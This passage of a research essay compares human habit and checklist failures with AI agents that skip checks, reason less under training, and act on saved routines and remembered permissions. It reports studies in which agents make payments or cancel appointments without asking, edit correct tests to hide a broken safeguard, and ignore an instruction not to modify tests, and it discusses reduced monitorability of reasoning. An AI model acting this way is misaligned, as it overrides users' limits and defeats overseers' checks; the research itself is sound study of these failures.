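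Degani and Wiener saw pilots reach out and touch the checklist card, then recite the items from memory without taking the card out of its slot. The pilots had kept the movement as part of the routine after they stopped reading, which gives some reason to doubt that pointing prevents missed checks. Pointing seems more likely to work when a second person has to confirm something that changes each time, such as a new altitude.

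Timing can help too. Degani and Wiener advise completing critical checklists early, away from other demanding tasks, and putting the most important items first, before any interruption. That order did not help in Detroit, where flaps were the first item but nobody started the list. A fixed cue might have helped more. Many pilots switch on the taxi light as a reminder when they receive clearance to land, but Berman saw only one who always looked at the switch at 500 feet above the ground. Such a habit can ensure that a check happens, but not that the person looks carefully.

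Some electronic checklists detect the state of certain controls and let the crew go straight to the items that still need attention, so pilots spend less time confirming what is already correct. Only one of the 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so Dismukes and Berman could not compare error rates. They also suggest planting faults in simulator sessions, or having an instructor quietly ask one pilot to make a mistake. This would show pilots how many errors they miss, which ordinary flights rarely do.

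In *Automatization and familiarity in repeated checking*, Dek, van den Hout and colleagues (2015) reason that if familiarity makes checking automatic, changing how the object looks should make checking less automatic. Doing this in a cockpit would have a drawback, because pilots also rely on controls being where they expect them.

### When the check joins the routine

This research predicts that a check that is repeated in the same form and almost never finds anything will become part of the routine and stop catching errors. People will still perform it and give the expected answer, but that answer will depend less and less on what they see.

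There is fairly good evidence that checks become quick and automatic. The evidence that people then miss more faults is weaker, because none of these researchers varied the number of uneventful checks and counted the faults people overlooked afterwards. People are also unlikely to stop catching faults entirely, since crews on the flights Berman studied caught about half of the 62 errors in setting up aircraft systems.

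The prediction describes the situation of a person who approves nearly every permission prompt. Applying it to an agent's checks of its own work is more speculative. A test program makes the same comparison on its thousandth run as on its first, so the closer parallel is a model that writes "verified" without having looked at the current state of the file or system.

Researchers could plant a fault after 5, 50 or 200 uneventful checks, keep the instruction to check in the context window, and measure whether the agent becomes less likely to find the fault. They could repeat the test with more frequent faults to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of faults being rare. The trajectory would also show whether the agent made a tool call to inspect the item before reporting that it was correct. If the agent stops making that call as uneventful checks accumulate but still gives the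 same report, it is doing something close to what the Delta crew did.

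## Do language models have an automatic mode?

The Delta pilot who answered in less than a second could have looked at the flap handle properly, and on another flight he might have. Research on automatic action assumes that a person can do the same task with close attention or with very little, and that practice reduces how much they need. This may not apply to language models at all.

Language models may have only an automatic mode. The strongest case for this is in *Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025), a review that compares language models with people under hypnosis.

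### Routines without a supervisor

Riva and colleagues build on Norman and Shallice's distinction between contention scheduling and a supervisory system. They argue that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system but leaves contention scheduling intact, so a hypnotised person can carry out complex actions without monitoring them well. In their view, a language model has only contention scheduling. Pieces of text compete to influence the next word, and no other system checks whether the result suits the goal. The user's prompt acts as a temporary, external supervisor.

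This would explain why models often elaborate on a false premise instead of challenging it, and why an instruction hidden in a document can take over an agent's behaviour. It would also make compaction more serious than a memory lapse, because an agent that lost an instruction would lose part of its only supervisor.

The comparison with contention scheduling is loose, though. Contention scheduling ends with one schema in control. A model's attention mechanism, which shares little with human attention except the name, blends information from many parts of the text and recalculates the blend for each word, so no single part has to take or keep control. The prompt also does only part of a supervisor's job. It can bias what the model does, but it cannot detect that something has gone wrong, because the user wrote it before the work began.

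Much of the review's description of models comes from older work. Riva and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that called models "stochastic parrots", and they cite a 2022 paper when they treat step-by-step reasoning as a structure that users impose by asking for it. Developers now train models to reason in writing without being asked, and many agents do so before every action. Users therefore no longer have to request this reasoning, though that doesn't prove it supervises anything.

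Riva and colleagues also weaken their own claim later in the review, where they accept that models have some emergent ability to monitor themselves, although it is often poorly calibrated. They describe the problem more as a lack of reliable self-evaluation than as a missing component, and leave open whether models have any general supervisory capacity.

A model with unreliable monitoring would catch some mistakes by itself and miss others, whereas a model with no monitoring would correct a mistake only after a person or a tool result revealed it. If monitoring is unreliable, researchers could look for a pattern in the missed mistakes. The review reports no experiment that would distinguish the two cases.

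### Showing fifteen models the same word again

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, used repetition priming, the tendency to process a repeated word more easily, to test for automatic and controlled modes. They reasoned that an automatic response should survive a long gap between repetitions because it depends mainly on the word itself, while a controlled response should be easier to disrupt because it depends on context.

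The 15 models tested had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other eight were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests.

In the main experiment, each model classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, and the earlier words and answers stayed in the context window. Ren and Wang measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, and how much that changed from the first appearance to a later one:

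margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

priming at appearance i = marginᵢ − margin₁

A positive value means repetition helped. With natural logarithms, a priming value of 1 means repetition multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7.

| Test | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Priming at the fourth appearance | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 |
| Longer gap between appearances | No significant effect in any of 7 | Significantly less priming in 5 of 8 |
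| Earlier answers replaced with dots | Average +0.70 | Average −2.36 |
| Answer labels swapped partway through | Significant priming in 3 of 7 | Significant priming in none |
| Ten attention heads switched off (Llama 3) | +6.89 fell to +2.62 | +2.05 fell to +1.97 |

Repetition helped six of the instruction-tuned models and hindered two. In the Qwen 2.5 family, which Ren and Wang tested at four sizes, size made a large difference only in the instruction-tuned versions. Their priming fell from +3.78 in the smallest model to −4.14 in the largest, while priming in the base models stayed between +5.2 and +5.6.

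The attention heads in the last row are components that determine which earlier text a model draws on. Ren and Wang chose the ten whose focus on a word's earlier appearances best predicted priming. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads instead left the Llama 3 base model at +6.12. Most instruction-tuned models also drew on the earlier appearances, but the extent to which they did barely predicted their answers.

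In a second experiment, the models completed sentences that allowed many endings, such as one about a man seeing his doctor, for which the target word was "rash". All the models were more likely to produce the target word if it had appeared earlier. The effect was again larger in base models, and it faded with longer gaps only in instruction-tuned models.

Ren and Wang gave matching tasks to people. In a group of 40, the average time to classify a word fell from 648 milliseconds at its first appearance to 539 at its fourth, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%. Another 38 people completed sentences, producing the target word 11.2% of the time without having seen it, 28.4% after one exposure and 41.7% after three. In both groups the benefit shrank with longer gaps, as it did in most instruction-tuned models, but repetition never made people worse.

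Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, while instruction-tuned models process them in a controlled way. Agents normally run on instruction-tuned models, so the result, if anything, counts against Riva and colleagues.

Both parts of this result have simpler explanations. A base model could be copying its earlier answer, which would explain why replacing the answers with dots removed about 85% of the priming. Instruction-tuned models may have learned to avoid repeating themselves, a possibility that Ren and Wang acknowledge.

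The experiments are weak evidence about agents. Seeing a word four times in one session is not much like years of practice, and a model does most of its learning before the session starts. The task did not require a model to hold back its usual answer, so it could not show whether models make slips or miss checks. The models were also small, and priming in the Qwen instruction-tuned models changed sign between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it is risky to extend the trend to the much larger models behind today's agents.

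### The same computation for each token

Practice left the experienced golfers with attention to spare while they putted. A familiar task does not free up capacity in a language model this way, because a standard model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) once through the same stack of layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how much step-by-step work fits into one such pass. They broke the model's calculations into simple operations and found the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, this chain is at most

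depth = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, and the familiarity of the task does not enter the formula. The total amount of calculation also grows with the text, because the model has more to draw on, but a familiar text costs as much as an unfamiliar one of the same length.

Some models use different parameters for different tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion parameters that uses only 9.8 billion for each token. Most of the parameters in its layers are in small subnetworks called experts, and each layer sends a token to 8 of its 256 experts. Familiar and unfamiliar tokens may go to different experts, but each layer uses the same number for both.

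The same model can produce predictable text faster by using small add-on modules to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. The full model still checks every token, unlike a practised pilot who saves time by reciting a checklist from memory without doing the checks.

A model can use the same amount of computation on every step without monitoring every step equally. On a familiar step, nearly all of that computation may go towards continuing the usual pattern, so an instruction in the context window has little influence. The result would look like a capture error, although the model would not have run short of attention.

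Two tasks can also interfere with each other inside a model. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences one word at a time, then asked models what the sentences meant. Some sentences were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." The models could ignore the sums in one condition but had to solve them in another.

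Solving the sums made GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini more likely to answer as though the bartender had blended the cocktail, though o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. Four other models did about equally well whether they solved the sums or ignored them. People showed a similar tendency, but only 14 remained in the analysis. Their accuracy was 6.4 percentage points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones when they solved the sums, and 3.5 points lower when they ignored the sums.

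These three models used the usual meaning in place of the stated one more often when they had other work to do. Emura and Sugawara caution that the wording of the prompts may have influenced the result. They did not vary how much practice the models had, so the experiment cannot show whether a familiar task would have interfered less.

Newer designs may not be limited to one pass per token. A looped model sends a token through the same layers several times, and some versions can vary the number of passes. If such a model used fewer passes for familiar work, the effect would be closer to that of practice in people.

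The Information reported in 2026 that a new technique in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking (*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*). Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note reports that the technique is looping, and quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Neither statement shows whether the number of loops varies from token to token.

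### When agents skip the reasoning

A model may write a lot or very little before it acts. Within a single pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a standard model can build further on a result from the top layer only by writing it down as a token and reading it back in. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem. A model must therefore use text for a task that needs a long enough chain of steps, but it can finish a short task without writing any reasoning.

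Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that early in a model's written reasoning, its internal activity already held a rough hint of the final answer. The hint reflected pattern matching more than a precise plan. On problems that combined several steps, the answer became clear only near the end.

The limit on how much work a model can do without writing out its steps has risen slowly. Among open models with readable reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000 operations. But depth is only a rough guide to how hard a task a model can do without writing, because training can let it do more with the same number of operations. Sheffield and colleagues describe 2024 work by Deng and others, who trained models to do in one pass what had taken several written steps. This is perhaps the closest thing a model has to human practice, since steps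 it once wrote out become fast and no longer appear in its text.

Other researchers train agents to decide when to write. Earlier methods had the agent choose an action with and without reasoning, then dropped the reasoning if the choice was the same. Doing this at every turn of a long job is slow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, use a cheaper test that also takes later turns into account:

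1. They start with a successful run in which the agent reasoned before every action.
2. They delete the reasoning from one turn, beginning with the second turn and working forwards.
3. They calculate how likely the model is to produce the original action at that turn, and at each later turn, without the deleted text.
4. If no action becomes less likely by more than a set amount, they leave the reasoning out. Otherwise, they put it back.
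5. They train the model on the shortened runs.
6. They let the model attempt new tasks and reward success. They apply the same test to successful attempts, and train the model to stop reasoning at once on turns where the test found it unnecessary.

If ℓ is the average log-probability of an action's tokens, the condition in step 4 is

ℓ(action with the reasoning) − ℓ(action without it) ≤ ε

for the current action and every later one. Cheng and colleagues chose this measure after finding that a small drop in ℓ usually meant the model would still produce the original action.

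They tried the method on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and compared it with similar training that did not encourage skipping.

| Kind of task | Turns without reasoning | Reasoning tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated science experiments | 70% | 2,073 before, 1,403 after | 74.6% before, 73.3% after |
| Online shopping | 56% | 2,702 before, 535 after | 52.0% before, 53.4% after |
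| Using apps | 52% | 3,545 before, 1,900 after | 65.3% before, 65.1% after |
| Searching for answers | 6% | 2,163 before, 822 after | 35.8% before, 35.0% after |

In the table, "before" means training without the skipping method and "after" means training with it. The agent wrote 32% to 80% less reasoning with almost no loss of success. In the science tasks, the final stage of training made the agent reason on fewer turns but write about twice as much when it did. Skipping too much reasoning can lower success, however. In the shopping tasks, one variant of the training cut reasoning to 124 tokens, and success fell to 46%.

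Cheng and colleagues also noticed that several larger agents sometimes acted without writing any reasoning, although this method had not trained them to. So an agent can have something like an automatic mode, in the limited sense that it acts on some turns without deliberating in writing. It often follows an earlier plan through several such turns, much as a selected schema keeps control of a person's actions.

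The method judges reasoning by whether it changes the action, which is a problem for oversight. Suppose an agent considers before every command whether the user wanted to be asked first, and the answer is nearly always no. The method would remove this reasoning from the turns where the answer is no, because it changes nothing there, and keep it on the rare turns where the answer is yes. But the trained agent has to judge whether a turn needs reasoning before it has done any, so it may learn to skip the reasoning on all turns of this kind, including those where the user wanted to be asked.

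That is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues measured success and length of reasoning, not missed exceptions. The method never removes the reasoning from the first turn, so a constraint the agent writes there could still guide later actions. Researchers could test this by giving both versions of the agent a rare exception on an easy turn, with the instruction still in the context window.

### What is left for a monitor to read

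Many developers use a monitor, often another model, to check an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. In the science tasks, such a monitor would have nothing to read on 70% of the trained agent's turns, because those turns contained no reasoning.

Estimates of how much unreadable work a model can do can depend heavily on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that produces text by refining it over many passes. The model can do about 1.1 times as much unreadable step-by-step work as the corresponding standard model if people can understand the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times as much if they can't.

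Reasoning has also become less useful to monitors in a widely used model, OpenAI's Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's description of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but say the cause is unclear.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

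That limit is more reassuring about elaborate hidden plans, which would take a lot of reasoning, than about missed checks. An agent can publish a program or delete a folder with a single command, and issuing that command takes very little reasoning.

The monitor can still read the actions, since an agent cannot publish anything without a tool call. If the monitor also has the user's instructions, it can detect that the agent is about to publish without having asked, whether or not the agent wrote down a reason. To prevent the mistake, it has to check this before the program carries out the call.

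It is harder to find out why the agent didn't ask. If the agent writes out no reasoning, it may have considered the instruction internally and set it aside, or the instruction may have had no effect even though it was in the context window. The trajectory can show the same tool call in both cases.

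## Agents with saved routines and remembered permissions

When an agent acts without writing any reasoning, investigators have little evidence to work with. But some agents keep part of their routine outside the model, where people can read it. A saved routine is a procedure that an agent stores from past work and can run again without having to work it out again. A remembered permission is a note that the user allows something, and the agent receives this note again in later sessions.

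Developers build saved routines to give agents some of the benefits of practice. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, turn repeated tasks into scripts and call this habit formation. They use the term only as an analogy, borrowing the distinction between controlled and automatic processing without claiming that the underlying processes are alike. Both work for Pheo, a company that builds saved routines for agents.

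### Turning repeated tasks into scripts

Weber and Taneja asked four models to turn 42 questions into database queries, three times each. One model wrote an identical query all three times for 26 of the questions, and the other three did so for 11 to 13. Much of the variation was harmless, since the models got all three attempts right on 76% to 86% of the questions. Working out each query afresh took a lot of computation, though. In the three models that report reasoning separately, at least 95% of the text they generated was reasoning to work out a plan that never changed.

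The proposed system works as follows:

1. The agent searches records of its past runs for decisions it nearly always made the same way, and fixes them as steps in a script. It leaves the decisions that varied to the model.
2. A guard reads each new request and decides whether a script covers it.
3. If the guard accepts the request, the script runs without further reasoning. If not, the model works the task out as before.
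4. Before a script goes into use, it has to pass four checks. The first confirms that the older method still works as a fallback, and the second that the script keeps the existing safety rules. The third compares the script's steps with the original agent's, and the fourth is a trial on real work that ends with a person's approval.

The experiments tested the scripts and the guard, but not the whole set of checks. Weber and Taneja also propose a version of outcome devaluation, the test used to identify habits in rats. They would make a script's goal worthless in a simulation and see whether the system stopped running the script, but they report no result. A fixed script does not represent the value of its outcome, so any sensitivity to a change in that value would have to come from the guard or from whatever can withdraw the script.

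### What the guard lets through

To measure consistency, Weber and Taneja sent the system 456 requests five times each. For each request, it chose the same script and filled in the same values every time. However, 51 of the 456 answers were wrong, in every case because the guard had filled in a wrong value, which it repeated in all five runs. The most common errors were in dates. Some scripts selected orders placed before an end date, and the guard supplied the last day of the month instead of the first day of the next, so the query missed orders from that last day.

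The first guard looked for exact phrases and accepted none of 40 reworded questions. They all went to the model instead, which was safe but left the scripts unused. A second guard, which used a small language model, accepted 39 of the 40 and got one of those wrong (2.6%). Asked about "product-category support tickets", it searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product". The query ran normally and returned 0 when the answer was 19.

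Weber and Taneja then wrote 80 questions close to the limits of what the scripts could handle. The guard accepted 50 and got 13 of them (26%) wrong. The check that compares a script's steps with the original agent's could not have caught 11 of the 13 at any threshold, because it records which tools a script uses and what kind of value each one receives, but not the value itself.

A capture error here would be running a similar script instead of the right one. The guard was wrong on only 4.2% of questions that fell between two similar scripts. In 9 of the 13 failures, it chose the right script but gave it the wrong value, which is more like the everyday slip of using the wrong object.

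The guard made errors closer to capture when the collection of scripts grew. When the collection held at least 20 scripts and one was similar to the question, the guard accepted 18.8% of questions that no script could answer. It made no such errors in 66 attempts with a similar script in a smaller collection, or in 154 attempts with a large collection and no similar script. A script that passes every check can therefore become unsafe when somebody adds another script to the collection.

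In a second task, a model decided whether to look something up before answering, and learned from its past mistakes. Overall accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points. But the mistakes had taught the model that it looked things up too often, and it began to skip some lookups that it needed. This happened on 7.1% of questions, up from none before learning. The size of the increase is uncertain because identical runs could differ by as much as 11.8 points, but the change went the same way in all six runs.

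### Choosing the next tool by frequency

A simpler design, *AutoTool*, uses patterns in the order of an agent's tool calls to choose some calls without running the model, and saves no complete routine. Jia and Li (2026) examined 6,014 tool calls by an agent doing simulated science experiments and found that one call often predicted the next. For example, after moving to a new place, the agent looked around 88.7% of the time.

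It first finds past sequences that match the agent's last two calls and adds up how often each tool came next. A tool's frequency score is

frequency = (w / W) × (1 − k^(−W))

where w is the weight of past evidence for that tool, W is the total for all candidates, and k is a constant such as 1.1. The second factor keeps the score low while there is little evidence. AutoTool averages this score with a measure of how well the tool's description fits the agent's latest written thought. If the average passes 0.1, AutoTool tries to fill in the details of the call from earlier steps, and consults the model only if it cannot.

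Suppose one tool came next in 9 of 10 matching sequences. Its frequency score is 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. Even if its description has nothing to do with the agent's thought, the average is about 0.28, well above the threshold. The tool can therefore be selected on frequency alone, much as a strong schema can be selected in Norman and Shallice's model without support from the person's current goal.

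Jia and Li give three failures from the logs of a household simulation:

- An agent that had to put two CDs in a safe was standing at a desk with the first one. AutoTool told it to put the CD in a drawer, which was the wrong place and out of reach.
- An agent picked up a bar of soap at a countertop, and AutoTool sent it to the countertop where it already was.
- An agent arrived at a sink, and AutoTool tried to open it, because opening usually follows going to a container.

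The first and third look like familiar routines displacing the right action. But the model did not lose track of the task, because AutoTool made these choices without calling it. AutoTool never makes two such choices in a row and limits them to 30% of all steps, so the model soon receives the result and can correct the mistake. It also labels these steps in the agent's history, whereas a person usually has no record of which steps they did automatically.

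AutoTool cut calls to the model by 15% to 25% on average, and agents usually made about as much progress as before. In the household simulation, though, its attempts to fill in the details of a tool call succeeded less than a third of the time. These errors did little harm there because an impossible action does nothing, but a wrong guess in a shell or an email account could delete something.

### Looking before each step

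Li (2026) argues in *PreAct* that skilled people work fast but still glance at the screen and slow down when something looks wrong. PreAct therefore saves a successful run as a series of expected screens, with an action for each. On later runs, it performs an action only if the screen matches, and otherwise hands the task back to the agent. Repeated tasks ran 8.5 to 13 times faster.

These checks compare the screen with what should appear at that point in the routine. In Li's program for adding a phone contact, the check after entering the first name looks only for the last-name field, which would be there even if the first name were wrong. If a user asked to be consulted before saving just this once, no check would detect that the agent had saved without asking. Norman's driver had the same problem, because every junction on his way home looked as it should.

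PreAct also reruns each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate evaluator confirms that it did the task. Without this test, faulty programs accumulated and performance on repeated tasks declined. In the experiments, the evaluator was the benchmark's own scoring program, which an agent in real use would not have. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) attributes most failures of saved procedures, including their reuse where they are unsafe, to the lack of such a test. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors can also multiply, because an agent that copies a faulty past run may save the result as another example to copy.

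### Twenty chores and three hundred risky tasks

Scripts and tool sequences take some decisions away from the model, whereas a remembered permission leaves the decisions to the model but changes its estimate of what the user wants. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies how permissions given for trivial jobs affect later, riskier jobs.

They began with 20 coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or cancelling an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to ask, using one of six replies, such as "go ahead, no need to check with me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The 20 chores and six replies gave 120 combinations for each model.

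In a fresh session, the agent received its own note, a transcript of the earlier conversation, or no memory. It was then given one of 300 simulated tasks. In 200 of them, looking into the task revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal a problem. A model acting as judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

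In one example, Sonnet 4.6 deleted some benchmark results and saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It was later asked to apply settings that sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem with the user in all ten attempts without memory, but applied the settings without comment in all ten attempts with the note.

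The table shows how often each model acted without asking the user, on 100 everyday tasks and 100 coding tasks.

| Model | Everyday: no memory | Everyday: transcript | Everyday: note | Coding: no memory | Coding: transcript | Coding: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% | under 1% | 33% | 81% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% | under 1% | 11% | 49% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 6% | 9% | 38% |
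| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | under 1% | 2% | 5% |

Every model took more unsafe actions with a note than without memory, but the increase varied greatly between models. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, was barely affected. Notes usually did more harm than transcripts. The main exception was tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed. On those tasks, transcripts did about as much harm as notes for three of the five models.

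The agent also applied the permission to checks that would not have bothered the user. On the coding tasks with an optional check, notes raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 acted without running the check from under 1% to 66%. In an everyday example, a user asked the agent to cancel a duplicate appointment, and an optional comparison of the two bookings would have shown that they were for different people. Sonnet 4.6 ran the comparison every time without memory and never with the note, although the user had only asked it to stop requesting confirmation.

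A request for speed had a similar effect. When users said "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore. With a note of the request, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions on 51% to 72% of later tasks, depending on the type.

### What happens when a note loses its context

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways for a permission to spread. The agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it may apply a memory too broadly when it acts. They illustrate the first with a minimal example. Let c₀ be the situation in which the user gave the permission. A full note and a shortened one are

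full note = (act directly, in c₀)

shortened note = (act directly)

Assume that acting directly is right in c₀ and that the agent should check first everywhere else. An agent that follows the full note exactly skips no necessary checks. With the shortened note, it skips the check on every task outside c₀, so for a task x

rate of wrongly skipped checks = P(x is not in c₀)

Suppose 90 of the agent's next 100 tasks are clean-ups like the original chore, and the other 10 involve payments or access rights. With the full note, the agent acts directly on the 90 and checks the 10. With the shortened note, it acts directly on all 100, skipping 10 necessary checks. If the user then assigns 40 clean-ups and 60 other tasks, it skips 60 necessary checks, even though the note is unchanged and still correct for every clean-up.

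Real agents don't follow notes this strictly. If they acted on the note outside c₀ as often as the models did in the everyday tasks, Sonnet 4.6 would skip about 8 of the 10 checks, and Fable 5 would skip about one check in every 200 tasks.

In the earlier calculation for Norman's drive home, the error came from practice and noise. The agent here can err without either, after being given a single permission that it remembers perfectly.

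Across the five Claude models in the study, 69% to 94% of the notes were of the shortened kind, stating a standing rule for future sessions. Liang and colleagues also had a model rate the scope of 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The model rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

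Shortened notes explain only part of the effect, however. Notes rated as narrower still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those rated broadest. Only 15% of the notes written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule, but its notes still made it act unsafely more often. Transcripts, which omit nothing, also had an effect. In all these cases, the agent must have inferred a broader rule when it read the memory.

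It is debatable how far the agent is at fault when it follows a note like Sonnet 4.6's. The instructions for the later tasks were to be careful with risky or irreversible actions and to check with the user "when warranted". A person who read that the user never wants to be asked might reasonably decide that asking was not warranted. This defence is weaker when the agent skips an optional check it could have done itself, since the note did not cover such checks.

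The study shows that the effect exists but not how common it is in practice. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the effect, scripted the conversations and loaded the memory automatically. Five of the six models come from Anthropic, where one of the authors works.

### Ten correct repairs and a broken safeguard

Procedures, like permissions, can carry over to new situations. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, an agent repaired outdated tests. The program was correct and the agent could not edit it, so changing the test was the right repair. After up to 15 of these sessions, the agent received a broken safeguard with a correct test that detected the fault. It should have left the test alone and reported the problem.

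The table shows how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

| Model | No memory | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
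| Fable 5 | 0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

After one correct repair, two models made the error in more than half of later attempts. Opus 4.7 required more repairs to reach that rate. The figures are rough because each depends on only six notes, and Fable 5 refused to finish many of its sessions.

In one case, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Opus 4.7, following its note, rewrote the test to expect this. It then told the user that it had fixed the test in the usual way and that the program had a real security bug. The agent had noticed the mismatch and followed the routine anyway, so this was not a failure of monitoring.

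Two similar examples come from a set of deliberately impossible programming tasks, in which the instructions told agents not to modify the tests. Opus 4.8 first recognised that the task was different from the ones in its notes, but after a submission failed, it decided the old pattern applied after all and edited the test. Sonnet 5 dismissed the instruction as standard text that it could ignore. Both agents still had the instruction in the context window and had referred to it in writing, so neither had forgotten it.

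### Permissions that nobody gave

In the cases so far, the user had given a permission, if only a narrow one, but an agent's memory can also contain permissions that nobody gave. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the action, such as an outside report. For example, a user's statement that they live in Seattle could justify changing their profile, but a report from someone else could not.

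Zhan and colleagues tested 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48, at least some unauthorised claims (those from the wrong kind of source) became memories that looked like the user's own statements. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the systems saved 26% of the unauthorised claims. They gave too much authority to 17.8% of all unauthorised claims, so about two-thirds of the saved claims had lost the limits their source placed on them.

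When agents received memories of this kind, they took the unauthorised action half the time. In a test of one complete system, labels recording where each memory came from reduced the rate from 16.9% to zero, with no loss of legitimate work. But the labels would not help with the payment run, because the permission behind that note came from the user.

Permissions also change over time. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had one model keep a record of permissions while a second acted on the record without seeing the original history. In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. An accounting entry later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model added refreshments to the recorded permission, and the second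 placed a $6,000 order for them.

The second model carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the first model read the whole history at once and wrote a structured record, but 27.7% when the first model updated the same kind of record a piece at a time. In finance, the worst of the three settings, the record wrongly permitted 45.4% of unauthorised requests.

Once a false permission was in the record, the second model acted on it in 99% of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues corrected the record and changed nothing else, the model carried out only 1 of 390 unauthorised requests. They had chosen models that made no errors with a correct record, so the second figure understates the error rate for agents in general. The comparison still shows that the second model checked its permissions and that the fault was in the record.

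Agents can also record past actions as permissions. When Cerruti and colleagues added the second model's decisions to the history, the first model created 171 permission records supported only by those entries, compared with 4 after neutral entries. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the larger effect was that the agent carried out fewer legitimate requests.

Rebuilding the record from the full history at regular intervals reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but later updates could corrupt the record again. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found a similar problem with lessons that agents write for themselves. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 problems in one set. After ten rounds of updating its lessons from correct solutions to those problems, it solved about 53%. Repeated rewriting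 introduced errors, such as dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. Keeping the original examples generally worked at least as well as rewriting them into lessons.

### How these memories differ from habits

Weber and Taneja's scripts are the most like habits. A familiar cue starts them, and they run whether or not anyone still wants the result. Remembered permissions are much less like habits, partly because they need so little practice. The rats' habits took long training, and researchers have struggled to produce similar ones in people, but an agent can carry a permission into other tasks after one conversation.

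The rule is also stated in words, so it depends less on the surroundings in which it was formed. Charlton and Starkey's drivers found a familiar road demanding again when the scenery changed. The agents, however, formed their notes during coding chores and acted unsafely about as often in everyday tasks as in coding. With the note about deleting benchmark results, Sonnet 4.6 cancelled a care visit at which a patient was due to receive glaucoma drops. Liang and colleagues compare this with how people remember the gist of an event but forget the details that limited it, which is a finding about human memory rather than practised action.

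If an agent checks its action against an over-broad note, it finds no mismatch. In Reason's terms, the agent has made a mistake rather than a slip, so reminding it to pay attention would probably not help.

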